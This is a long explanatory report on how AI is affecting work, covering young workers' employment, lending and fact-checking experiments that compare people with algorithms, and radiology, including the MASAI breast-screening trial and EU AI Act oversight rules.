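Software development is one of the occupations where early-career employment fell substantially in the ADP data. Using data up to 2025, Polytechnique Insights put the number of young developers about 20 percent below the November 2022 peak. This is a fall in employment, whereas the 19 percent figure above measures how far one group lagged behind another.

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed all computer occupations, the gap for young workers barely moved, from 19.3 points to 19.0, so the wider result does not come mainly from developers. They use this to argue against explanations specific to technology, such as overhiring in the pandemic or a 2022 tax change that stopped US firms from deducting software development costs immediately. The argument holds for the overall pattern, but it does not show how much those two causes contributed to the fall among developers.

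Pay data provide little evidence about the effect on jobs. Young developers' base pay rose somewhat faster than older developers' for a while after ChatGPT appeared, but that may only mean that firms had stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, which raises the average without anyone getting a raise.

### France and Canada

In France, hiring has fallen much more than employment. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues examined permanent contracts in *Generative AI*, a study the Banque de France published in October 2026. Between November 2022 and March 2026, hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3 percent in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 percent in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*. Hires of young developers and computer engineers fell by 42 percent.

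Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* reports that contract terminations also fell, by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and 6 percent in the least exposed. An occupation that used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 100 would now hire 72 and lose 77. Its young workforce would shrink by only five a year, but people looking for a first job would find 28 fewer openings. Some of the drop in hiring may result from the drop in departures, because a firm that loses fewer people has fewer to replace.

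The study also covered about 6,000 firms, of which nearly 600 reported using AI intensively. The intensive users had hired fewer young people than the other firms, but their total employment was not significantly different. Bergeaud and colleagues measured AI use only in early 2026, long after the hiring gap had opened, so they cannot tell whether firms adopted AI before the gap appeared.

However, a Statistics Canada study found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased separations, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. For workers aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate in jobs with low exposure to AI fell from 4 percent before November 2022 to 3.3 percent before August 2026. In jobs where AI could more easily replace people, it fell from 3.2 to 3 percent. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen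 more in the second group.

Hiring in coding-intensive jobs did fall, from 2.5 to 1.9 percent. But it had been above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021, and Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, suspects that firms hired too many people then and have been adjusting since. The Bank of Canada looked at exposed occupations in general and found that their risk of unemployment had risen since 2019 relative to other occupations, because people without work were having more trouble finding jobs in them. Separation rates had stayed about the same in both groups.

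A weak job market hurts young people most even without AI, because so many of them are looking for a first job. Entrepreneur's *Everyone Blames AI for the Gen Z Job Crisis* reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis tried to separate the effect of the weak market from that of AI for Americans aged 18 to 24. Between April 2023 and late 2025, the shortage of openings added 2.9 percentage points to their unemployment rate, while employers' shift towards AI-related roles and more specialised skills added 1.1 points.

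## Lending and fact-checking: people, algorithms and mixtures of the two

Employment figures measure how many people firms keep on, but experiments can test whether those people make better decisions than software would. For example, a lender can send some applications to underwriters and others to an algorithm, or let people adjust the algorithm's recommendations, and then compare how the loans turn out. When an algorithm is more accurate than people, giving a person the final decision usually makes the results worse. People help most when they know something missing from the algorithm's data, or when they decide only the cases where its prediction is little better than a guess.

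### Car loans: underwriters against a formula

A customer who finances a car at an American dealership usually borrows from a lender they never meet. As Khoei (2025) explains in *When Models Fail*, the dealer sends the application electronically to several lenders. At each lender, an underwriter or a program decides whether to make the loan and on what terms. Interested lenders submit bids, and the dealer picks one. A lender that bids a higher interest rate earns more on each loan it wins but is less likely to win.

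In 2013 one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States introduced a program that could make the whole lending decision. The lender randomly assigned each application to the program or to a human underwriter, with equal odds. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied about 2 million of these applications, which led to roughly 140,000 loans. The program replaced the underwriter on its half of the applications, so the experiment compares people with full automation and does not test a mixture of the two.

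The program's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit than the underwriters' loans, or about $2,910 instead of $2,640 on $10,000 invested. They also defaulted 6.8 percent less often, at a rate of about 22 percent instead of 23.5, a difference of 1.6 percentage points.

Many of the loans were still running when the study ended, so Jansen and colleagues estimated their eventual profit from the record of older loans. This probably did not distort the result much, because among the roughly 19,000 loans whose full term had ended, the program's advantage was 2.5 points, close to the 2.7 points for all loans.

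"Better" here means better for the lender. The program charged interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher on average, so some of the extra profit came from borrowers paying more interest. But its borrowers also defaulted less, so higher rates alone can't explain the result.

The program was a simple equation that combined risk factors such as income and credit score, with weights from a statistical regression, according to the appendix that Jansen and colleagues published with the final article. Underwriters had to follow the lender's guidelines, which sorted borrowers into tiers, and a borrower who barely qualified for a tier paid the same rate as the safest borrower in it. Some of the program's advantage may have come from replacing these coarse tiers, and finer guidelines might have helped the underwriters catch up.

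### Complex loans and commissions

The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that underwriters and the program performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans in the experiment, but the underwriters' results fell sharply on riskier and more complex loans while the program's stayed fairly stable. The program's profit advantage was 4.1 points among the quarter of borrowers with the lowest credit scores and 1.9 points among the quarter with the highest. These results contradict one argument for keeping underwriters, which is that their ability to consider unusual circumstances should make them most useful in difficult cases.

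Jansen and colleagues call a loan complex if defaults on similar loans are hard to predict. They think underwriters struggled because a person can weigh only so many facts at once. An applicant might have a low credit score, a past bankruptcy, a steady job and an old car, and the effect of each on the risk may depend on the others. An equation can combine dozens of such facts the same way every time.

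The other explanation is how the underwriters were paid. The lender wanted loans that would be profitable over several years, but it paid underwriters an average of $41 for each contract, as Indarte (2021) notes in a commentary on *Rise of the Machines*. They also received quarterly pay based on how their loans performed, which reduced the conflict, but an underwriter could still collect $41 for a loan that would default two years later.

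The conflict was strongest around one of the lender's own rules. If a high-risk borrower wanted a loan worth more than 125 percent of the car's value, the underwriter had to get an exception and charge a higher rate, which made the bid harder to win. Underwriters approved an unusually large number of loans right at the 125 percent limit. These borrowers had lower credit scores, heavier debts and more past bankruptcies than the program's borrowers at the limit, yet the underwriters charged them less than the program would have. On these loans, the program's profit advantage grew to 7.5 points, and its default rate after three years was 8 points lower.

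Commissions gave staff a reason to favour loans just under a limit, and using an equation removed that incentive. Some of the benefit of automation therefore came from correcting for a bad pay scheme. The lender might have gained part of that benefit by changing how it paid its staff, though it is hard to tell how much. Indarte points out that complex loans may also be easier to manipulate, in which case commissions would explain some of the apparent limits on human reasoning. Indarte also asks for data on rejected applicants, which would help to confirm that the random assignment had produced comparable groups.

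### The same kind of program in a crisis

The experiment ended before the COVID-19 pandemic, which made past data a poor predictor of who would repay. Khoei compared automated and human underwriting of American car loans before and after the pandemic began. Several lenders automated a much larger share of their decisions above certain credit scores. Khoei could therefore compare similar borrowers just above and just below those scores, even though the lenders did not randomly assign applications to automated or human underwriting.

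The two groups of loans defaulted at about the same rate before the pandemic, but the automated loans defaulted more often afterwards. Fully automated lenders also did worse than lenders that used both methods, particularly with borrowers who had low incomes or low credit scores. In the randomized experiment, however, the program had its biggest lead with low-score borrowers.

Underwriters had responded to the crisis by making smaller loans for shorter periods. Khoei argues that they foresaw layoffs in the worst-hit industries and distrusted credit scores that emergency payment relief had inflated. The loan records support the claim that underwriters became more cautious, but cannot confirm why. Lenders that had underwriters gave them only a modestly larger share of the work, because the existing staff were busy and hiring took time. Firms that want people to take over when a model fails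 therefore need to employ them beforehand.

### Letting lenders adjust the score

In a common arrangement that neither car-loan study tests, a person starts from an algorithm's recommendation and may override it. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a field experiment on this arrangement with 428 lenders. The lenders were suppliers that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay for goods later. All subscribed to Credit2B, a company whose neural network predicts whether a customer will pay on time. Credit2B turns the prediction into a score and a recommended credit limit.

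At the end of November 2018, a random half of the lenders received an on-screen slider to raise or lower a customer's limit if they had information that the model lacked. The other half still saw only the recommendation. Before the experiment, one lender had told the company that the scores were excellent for well-established businesses but fell short for others, with whom the lender had "developed a rapport".

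The lenders with the slider moved credit between customers, making many small cuts and fewer large increases, without lending more in total. Over the next three months, their customers' payment behaviour and credit scores improved more than those of the other lenders' customers. But all the improvement in credit risk came from private firms with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones on social media.

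This is compatible with the car-loan experiment, where people did worst on the hardest cases, because the cases were hard for different reasons. Underwriters struggled to combine the plentiful data on complex car loans. Obscure businesses had little data, and a supplier who had dealt with one for years could add what was missing. A case's difficulty is therefore a poor reason to hand it to a person, unless the person can get information the model lacks.

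Overrides can also serve aims that are not part of the model. When several suppliers were competing for a customer, the lenders with the slider took on worse credit risks than the others, but their sales orders grew more. Those overrides would be errors by the standard of a model that predicts only late payment, but a sales manager might not see them that way.

Costello and colleagues compared lenders who had more discretion with lenders who had less, since those without the slider could also depart from the recommendation within their employers' rules. They did not compare people with a machine working alone. Credit2B did not record the slider's position, so the researchers had to infer its use from the amounts lent. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The positive result for obscure borrowers is plausible, but three months is too short to show whether the overrides improved lending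 over a full business cycle.

### When should the machine decide?

The lending experiments compare fixed arrangements, but a firm could also choose an arrangement for each case, using the algorithm's estimate of how likely it is to be right. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) works out how to make that choice and tests the method on fact-checking. An August 2026 revision added a newer AI model.

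Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false, and could search the web for evidence. An AI model, GPT-4o, had already assessed each statement without web access. The researchers grouped statements that had received similar raw scores from the model and replaced each score with the share of the group that was true. The result, x, is a *calibrated* probability that a statement is true. For example, 70 percent of the statements with an x of 0.7 are true.

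If the AI decides alone, it should answer "true" when x is above one half and "false" when x is below. It is then right with probability x in the first case and 1 − x in the second, so its accuracy is always the larger of the two, written max(x, 1 − x). Let V(x) be the probability that a person who sees x gives the right answer. If the only aim is to get as many answers right as possible, the machine should decide whenever

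max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

and a person should decide otherwise.

To measure V(x), Agarwal and colleagues paid 1,501 Americans to judge 30 statements each, with a bonus for accuracy. When x was 0.5, people were right 62 percent of the time, while the AI would be right only half the time. When x was 0.81, the AI would be right 81 percent of the time and people 79 percent, so the AI should decide. Across all the statements, the AI did better when x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, and people did better in between.

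This is selective automation, with the cut-off based on measurements of how people handle doubtful cases. Some coding tools similarly approve an agent's routine actions automatically and ask the user about the rest.

The rule treats people's time as free. If a wrong answer costs L and a person's time costs c, a person should decide only when

(V(x) − max(x, 1 − x)) × L > c

At $20 an hour, 45 seconds of work costs 25 cents. When x is 0.5, the 12-point gain is worth 25 cents if a wrong answer costs more than about $2. When x is 0.65, people are right about 67 percent of the time, so they add only 2 points, which is worth 25 cents only if a wrong answer costs more than $12.50.

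### Why people did worse than the prediction they saw

V(x) should never fall below max(x, 1 − x), because anyone could match the AI's accuracy by copying its answer. People did worse than this when the AI was confident, because they gave its predictions too little weight and sometimes overruled it when they should not have.

They mostly did this because they overrated their own knowledge. Of the statements they marked as certainly false, 29 percent were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. The participants were amateurs, unlike the radiologists in an earlier experiment, who judged their own knowledge well but undervalued the software.

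People also made less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when x was 1 than when it was 0.5. This is partly sensible, since there is little point in researching a statement that is almost certainly true, and it seems to have harmed accuracy only modestly.

### Five arrangements compared

Agarwal and colleagues then used their estimate of V(x) to predict how well five arrangements would work and tested the predictions on new participants. The table gives the results and, for comparison, the accuracy of the AI on its own. The times are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw.

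| Who decides | Correct answers | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's predictions | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, who see every prediction | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People, who see one of three broad ratings | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| The AI alone | 73.3% | None |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without predictions | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people who see the predictions | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

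All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results, which is good evidence that the method works for this task. Showing people the AI's predictions made them more accurate, but they were still slightly less accurate than the AI alone. Dividing the statements between people and the AI was more accurate than either approach and cut the human work by more than half.

Once the AI was deciding the cases it was confident about, showing people its predictions on the rest added just 0.2 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The confident predictions could have helped people most, but people no longer handled those cases, and the predictions on the remaining cases gave them little useful information.

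Some organisations leave every decision to a person, by law or by choice. The predictions are worth showing to that person, since they raised accuracy by 3.4 points. A simple rating such as "likely false", "uncertain" or "likely true" would probably work as well as an exact probability.

People improve accuracy less when the AI is stronger. Agarwal and colleagues recalculated their results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, using their 2024 measurements of how people respond to predictions. With web access, the model alone was right on 86.4 percent of statements. Under the best policy, people would decide 13.9 percent of the statements but raise accuracy by only about 0.4 points. If people made the final decision on every statement, accuracy would fall to 83 percent. These figures assume that people would treat Sol's predictions as they treated GPT-4o's, but users who knew how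 good the newer model was might defer to it more.

The rule also relies on x staying calibrated. If conditions change, as they did for car lenders in 2020, people will not see confident mistakes unless the firm regularly checks a random sample of confident cases.

### What a hundred experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers a wider range of tasks than amateur fact-checking. It combines the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Because the tasks were scored in different ways, the meta-analysis expresses each difference in performance in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores vary.

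On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. A study that compares assisted people only with unassisted people can therefore make a system look successful when the AI would have done better alone.

The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, combining them with the AI improved on people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding people reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations. Both patterns appeared in one of the experiments, which used the same design for two tasks. People were right 55 percent of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 73 percent for the AI and 69 percent for the two together. When identifying birds, people were right 81 percent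 of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent.

In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can tell when to trust the AI if they are good at the task themselves, but not otherwise. This is a problem for human oversight, because a person's approval then adds least where the software is much better than the person. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer did not reliably help.

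The results also depended on the kind of task. Compared with the better of the two alone, people and AI together did 0.27 standard deviations worse when the task was to choose between fixed options, and 0.19 better when it was to create something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks was not statistically significant, since it came from only 34 comparisons, but the difference between the two kinds of task was. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work benefits more from the combination because it mixes parts that need insight with routine parts that AI can fill in. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers.

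Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a follow-up on generative AI, used AI agents to find and read the studies and draw results from 420 papers. Again, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most studies never tested the AI by itself. The human checks on the agents' work were also small. Still, almost none of the papers were in the earlier analysis, so the agreement between the two is reassuring.

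These averages mostly describe systems in which a person reviews every case, so they do not show that firms should remove people altogether. Agarwal and colleagues' best arrangement did better than either people or AI alone because it gave each different cases.

### Work without an answer key

The main objection to applying these results more widely is that much knowledge work lacks the known right answers and separable cases that these tasks had. Estimating V(x) requires many similar cases whose correct answers are known. Fact-checkers can use a database, and lenders eventually learn who repaid, though only for the loans they made. No such record exists for a company's choice of strategy or a lawyer's advice on a new kind of contract, and reasonable experts may disagree about the right answer even years later.

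Even the official answers used to score the fact-checking were unreliable. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 of the statements that GPT-5.6 Sol had supposedly got wrong, and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. If that proportion held for all its errors, the model's true error rate would be closer to 5 percent than 14. A sample of 20 allows only a rough estimate, but it suggests that a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point between two arrangements means very little.

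Handling cases separately can also lose information, as Cabot Bank found when it sent one customer's stop payments and overdrafts to different clerks. Software that settled the cases it could classify with high confidence and passed on the rest would split up customers' accounts in the same way. Long reports have the same problem, because two paragraphs can contradict each other even if each seems accurate on its own.

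Accuracy is also a narrow goal, because it counts every error equally. A lender may lose thousands of dollars on a bad loan but only the expected profit when it turns away a good customer. The customer's loss from the refusal does not appear in the lender's accounts. Agarwal and colleagues' method can use other goals, including ones that give some errors more weight, but only if the firm can measure them.

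None of this undermines the results for frequent, similar decisions whose outcomes a firm can check, such as many loans and insurance claims. For other work, the most promising idea is to give people and AI different parts of a task instead of having one review the other. In the generative AI studies, some division of labour was associated with better results, but the studies differed in too many other ways to show that it was the cause. The evidence from older AI is even weaker, because only three of the 106 experiments in the earlier analysis assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 standard deviations could easily have been chance.

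## Radiology: software reads the scan and a doctor signs the report

Radiologists interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images, and write reports for the doctors who ordered the images. The images are digital and plentiful, so the work suits software that learns from examples. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at the job within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later, AI tools are common in radiology, but American hospitals can't find enough radiologists. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Hinton has since said his forecast was only about image analysis.

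### More radiologists and more vacancies

Imaging Technology News (2024) reports that the number of radiologists enrolled in Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, rose 17.3 percent from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* gives a slightly higher 2023 figure of 37,482. A Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of employers found only 31,960, probably because it excludes self-employed radiologists.

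These totals respond slowly to new technology. Specialist training often takes five or six years, so a doctor who began it when Hinton spoke would have finished in about 2021 or 2022. Vacancies and training places can change faster, and they also suggest strong demand. The recruiting site RadBoard.io counted 7,469 advertised jobs in May 2026, including 1,470 that had been open for more than 60 days. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025.

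Surveys give widely different figures for radiologists' pay. Medscape, a medical news site, put the average at $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. Mousa gives $520,000, 48 percent more than in 2015, but consumer prices rose by more than a third over that decade. The Bureau's survey of employers found an average of $353,960 in May 2023. Radiology Business' *‘Understaffing is ubiquitous’ in radiology, according to new ACR/RBMA workforce survey* reports that 69 percent of radiologists surveyed in 2023 thought their organisation had too few staff.

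*This job has become the ultimate case study* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that US regulators had approved 1,357 AI medical devices by early 2026, 1,041 of them for radiology. But only about 30 percent of radiologists used AI routinely in 2025, according to Issue Number One, a journalism site at the City University of New York. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48 percent used it at all. In a 2024 survey by the American College of Radiology, only 46 percent of radiologists said the accuracy of AI met their expectations.

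### Limits of the software

Most of these tools do one task on one kind of image, such as checking a chest CT for lung nodules. A hospital would need dozens of them to cover a radiologist's daily work. Mousa notes that tools for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer make up about 60 percent of the total, but those conditions account for a minority of scans. A single model that could describe everything in an image would remove this obstacle.

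The tools also lose accuracy in new hospitals, by as much as 20 percentage points. Scanners differ, and developers often train on clear images with undisputed diagnoses, which are the cases doctors already find easiest. In 2024, 38 percent of the tools whose makers disclosed the number of test sites had been tested at only one hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a tool that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. More varied training data would help, but a hospital would still have to test a tool on its own patients before relying on it.

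Narrow, unreliable tools can even add work. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz of Stanford points out that someone has to follow up every abnormality the software flags and decide whether it is real. These faults help explain why AI has saved radiologists so little time, but not why hospitals want more radiologists than before.

### Other duties and growing demand

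A 2012 study at three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time reading images, and much of the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If software took over all the reading, each scan would need 64 percent of the labour it needs now, and the number of scans would have to rise by 56 percent to keep employment steady. The other duties would therefore preserve the occupation, but perhaps with far fewer radiologists. They offer much less protection to radiologists who read scans remotely, and software is beginning to take over some of those duties too. Rad AI, for instance, sells a tool that drafts the conclusions of reports, and its co-founder says it saves close to an hour a shift.

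Rising demand best explains the growth. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025. Demand also rose when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27 percent for X-rays and 98 percent for CT scans within a year. Faster results made scans more useful, and Americans with insurance had 60 percent more imaging per person in 2008 than in 2000. Demand grew enough to take up the labour saved, as it did for cloth in the nineteenth century.

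AI may have caused some of the recent increase in scans by making them quicker, but the population has also aged, more people have insurance, and emergency doctors order scans partly to protect themselves against lawsuits. Better software would not weaken those other causes. The American College of Radiology expects the number of radiologists to grow by 20.9 percent by 2055 if they keep leaving the profession at the current rate, and the number of scans to grow by 17 to 25 percent, depending on the type. It concludes that the shortage will stay about the same. This conclusion holds only if each radiologist keeps reading about as many scans as now, and better software might change that number.

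### Payment, licensing and liability

More scans mean more work for radiologists only if a radiologist has to read each one. In the United States, Medicare and Medicaid (the public scheme for people on low incomes) pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that let software issue the report would lose that income, however accurate the software was.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, also treats the two arrangements differently. The maker of an assistive tool has to show that the tool performs as well as those already on sale. The maker of an autonomous tool also has to show that the tool will reject any scan it cannot handle, such as one that is blurred or comes from an unusual scanner. Better software could meet this standard but could not change Medicare's payment rule.

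The head of New York's public hospital system told a conference that the system could replace "a great deal of radiologists with AI" if regulation allowed, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026). This was an opinion rather than the result of a trial, and a hospital executive has an obvious interest in lower costs.

Liability is a separate obstacle. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of US malpractice payouts, and Mousa reports that many insurance contracts now cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed. Insurers worry that one faulty program could harm many patients before anyone notices, while a careless doctor harms only their own patients. More accurate software would reduce claims but would not remove that risk. However, a manufacturer can agree to take on the liability itself, so a contract may remove this obstacle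 before better software does.

### What happened when radiologists saw the AI's predictions

One medical argument for requiring a doctor to read the scan is that doctors have information about the patient that the software lacks. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), using 227 radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the fact-checking experiment in the previous section.

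The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the round, they also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. For each possible abnormality, they estimated the probability that it was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Some radiologists read X-rays from different patients in each round. Others read the same X-rays with and without AI, in some cases at least two weeks apart so they would be less likely to remember the earlier prediction.

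The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. Its only input was the image. Since most chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers scored every answer against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

Accuracy here is the chance that a reader would give a higher probability of an abnormality to a randomly chosen patient who has it than to one who doesn't. CheXpert scored 0.85, better than 78 percent of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its prediction and the radiologist's own estimate would have scored 0.88. Yet seeing the predictions did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, and it slowed them by about 4 percent. The clinical history cut their average error by 4 percent, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

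The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, so they had not ignored it. They did better when the AI predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. These gains and losses cancelled out in the average.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence. It uses odds, which are the probability that the abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

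log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is the factor by which it should multiply the odds of an abnormality. A radiologist who combined that evidence correctly with their own assessment would have b and d both equal to 1. The radiologists' estimated values were 0.26 for b, the weight on the AI's evidence, and 0.88 for d, the weight on their own assessment, so they gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. For example, if a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20 percent and the AI's prediction should multiply the odds by nine, the correct estimate is 69 percent, but a radiologist with these weights would estimate 34 percent.

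The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. This can explain why the predictions made some readings worse, whereas underweighting good evidence only wastes some of its value. If an abnormality affects one patient in ten, an AI estimate of 30 percent for a particular patient is, taken alone, a reason for concern. But the radiologist may already have seen the shadow that raised the AI's estimate, in which case the estimate adds little new information. If the AI usually gives 60 percent for a shadow that size, 30 percent is mild evidence that the patient is healthy. In 22.5 percent of the readings, a radiologist who made this mistake would have moved in the wrong direction, and seeing the prediction did increase the average error in those readings.

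The researchers then worked out who should handle each case. For one common finding, a cloudy area in the lung, the best policy sent most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who had not seen the AI's prediction. It sent few cases to a radiologist who had seen the prediction. Even when the researchers treated a missed diagnosis as extremely harmful, the policy involved radiologists in only about half of the cases. This is selective automation, and as in the fact-checking experiment, the gain came from dividing the cases between the AI and people.

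The experiment tested an old model that the radiologists had only just started using, on patients who had already been treated. Radiologists who used the same tool every day and learned how their patients fared might judge it more accurately. This is a reason to run trials in working clinics, and there has been a large one in breast screening.

### Breast screening: one radiologist or two

Breast screening had adopted computer assistance once before, with poor results. In 1998, the FDA approved a system that marked suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays). Medicare paid radiologists $7 extra for using such software, and by 2010 they used it on about 74 percent of American mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics with the software did 20 percent more biopsies without finding more cancer.

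Mousa also describes a 2004 experiment in which specialists who saw the computer's marks found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without the marks found 68 percent. The gap was widest for cancers the computer had missed, so the specialists seem to have been reassured by the absence of a mark. In the chest X-ray experiment, by contrast, radiologists trusted the AI too little.

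The Swedish MASAI trial used AI both to mark suspicious areas and to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. Normally two radiologists read every one. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to either this standard double reading or the new arrangement, which worked as follows:

1. The software, Transpara, looked for suspicious lumps and calcium deposits in each view of the breast and marked them.
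2. It gave the whole examination a raw score from 0 to 98, based on the most suspicious finding.
3. It converted this to a risk score from 1 to 10. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* explains that the makers had set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would receive each score.
4. Examinations with a score of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 went to two. The radiologists could see the software's marks.

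If exactly a tenth of women scored 10, a hundred examinations would need 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45 percent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, gives the actual reduction in readings as 44 percent (Sánchez, 2026). The time saved could be different if radiologists took longer over a scan when they knew nobody else would check it.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. They concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, after a mammogram that seemed clear. The table combines them with the detection rates Sánchez reports from an earlier analysis of the same women.

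| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that the new arrangement would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 percent. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, and the plausible range ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial therefore narrowly met its goal, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

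The increase in cancers found is well established, but its value to patients is less certain. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. The next screening may have caught some of the other additional cancers, in which case those women gained from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses, so it doesn't show how many cancers were in each group.

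MASAI is still the strongest evidence in medicine for a particular way of reducing human checks, because it measured the whole arrangement on real patients. It can't show whether the extra cancers were found because of the software's marks or because of how it assigned readers. It also didn't test screening without radiologists, since at least one read every mammogram. In a statement announcing the results, quoted by the health-care news outlet AJMC, Gommers said the findings may justify using AI to ease radiologists' workload so that they can do other clinical work.

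If software cleared low-risk mammograms by itself, it would miss some cancers that screening now finds. In a Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1 percent of the cancers that screening had found and lower scores to the other 12.9 percent. In 100,000 women with 500 such cancers, about 65 would be spread among 90,000 low-scoring examinations, so a radiologist would have to read about 1,400 of those examinations to find one cancer. At $10 a reading, roughly what Agarwal and colleagues paid for a chest X-ray, that is $14,000 per cancer, which many health systems would probably consider worth paying. A newer version scored 93.5 percent of the cancers at 10, which would double the cost to about $28,000. The case for having a radiologist read the low-scoring examinations therefore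 weakens as the software improves, even though the harm from each missed cancer stays the same.

### Reports without a doctor

A few products already report some scans without a radiologist. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which can issue reports on chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence and leaves all others to radiologists.

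The best-documented American example is IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the back of the eye for damage from diabetes. The FDA lets it give a result without a doctor. According to Mousa, the patient must be an adult with no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease, and the clinic must supply two sharp photographs of a set resolution. If glare or poor focus spoils them, the software must stop and refer the patient to a specialist. The manufacturer accepts liability for the software's errors as long as the clinic follows these rules. Sánchez describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which an autonomous system for this test detected 87.2 percent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of people without the eye disease.

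Both products answer a narrow question and pass the cases they can't settle to a person, as the invoice software sends exceptions to a clerk. Neither replaces a radiologist's general judgement on an unfamiliar scan.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The degree of oversight should match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The article does not require a person to confirm each result, except under a special rule for systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits. It therefore seems to allow software to report some normal scans on its own under a hospital's supervision.

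These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

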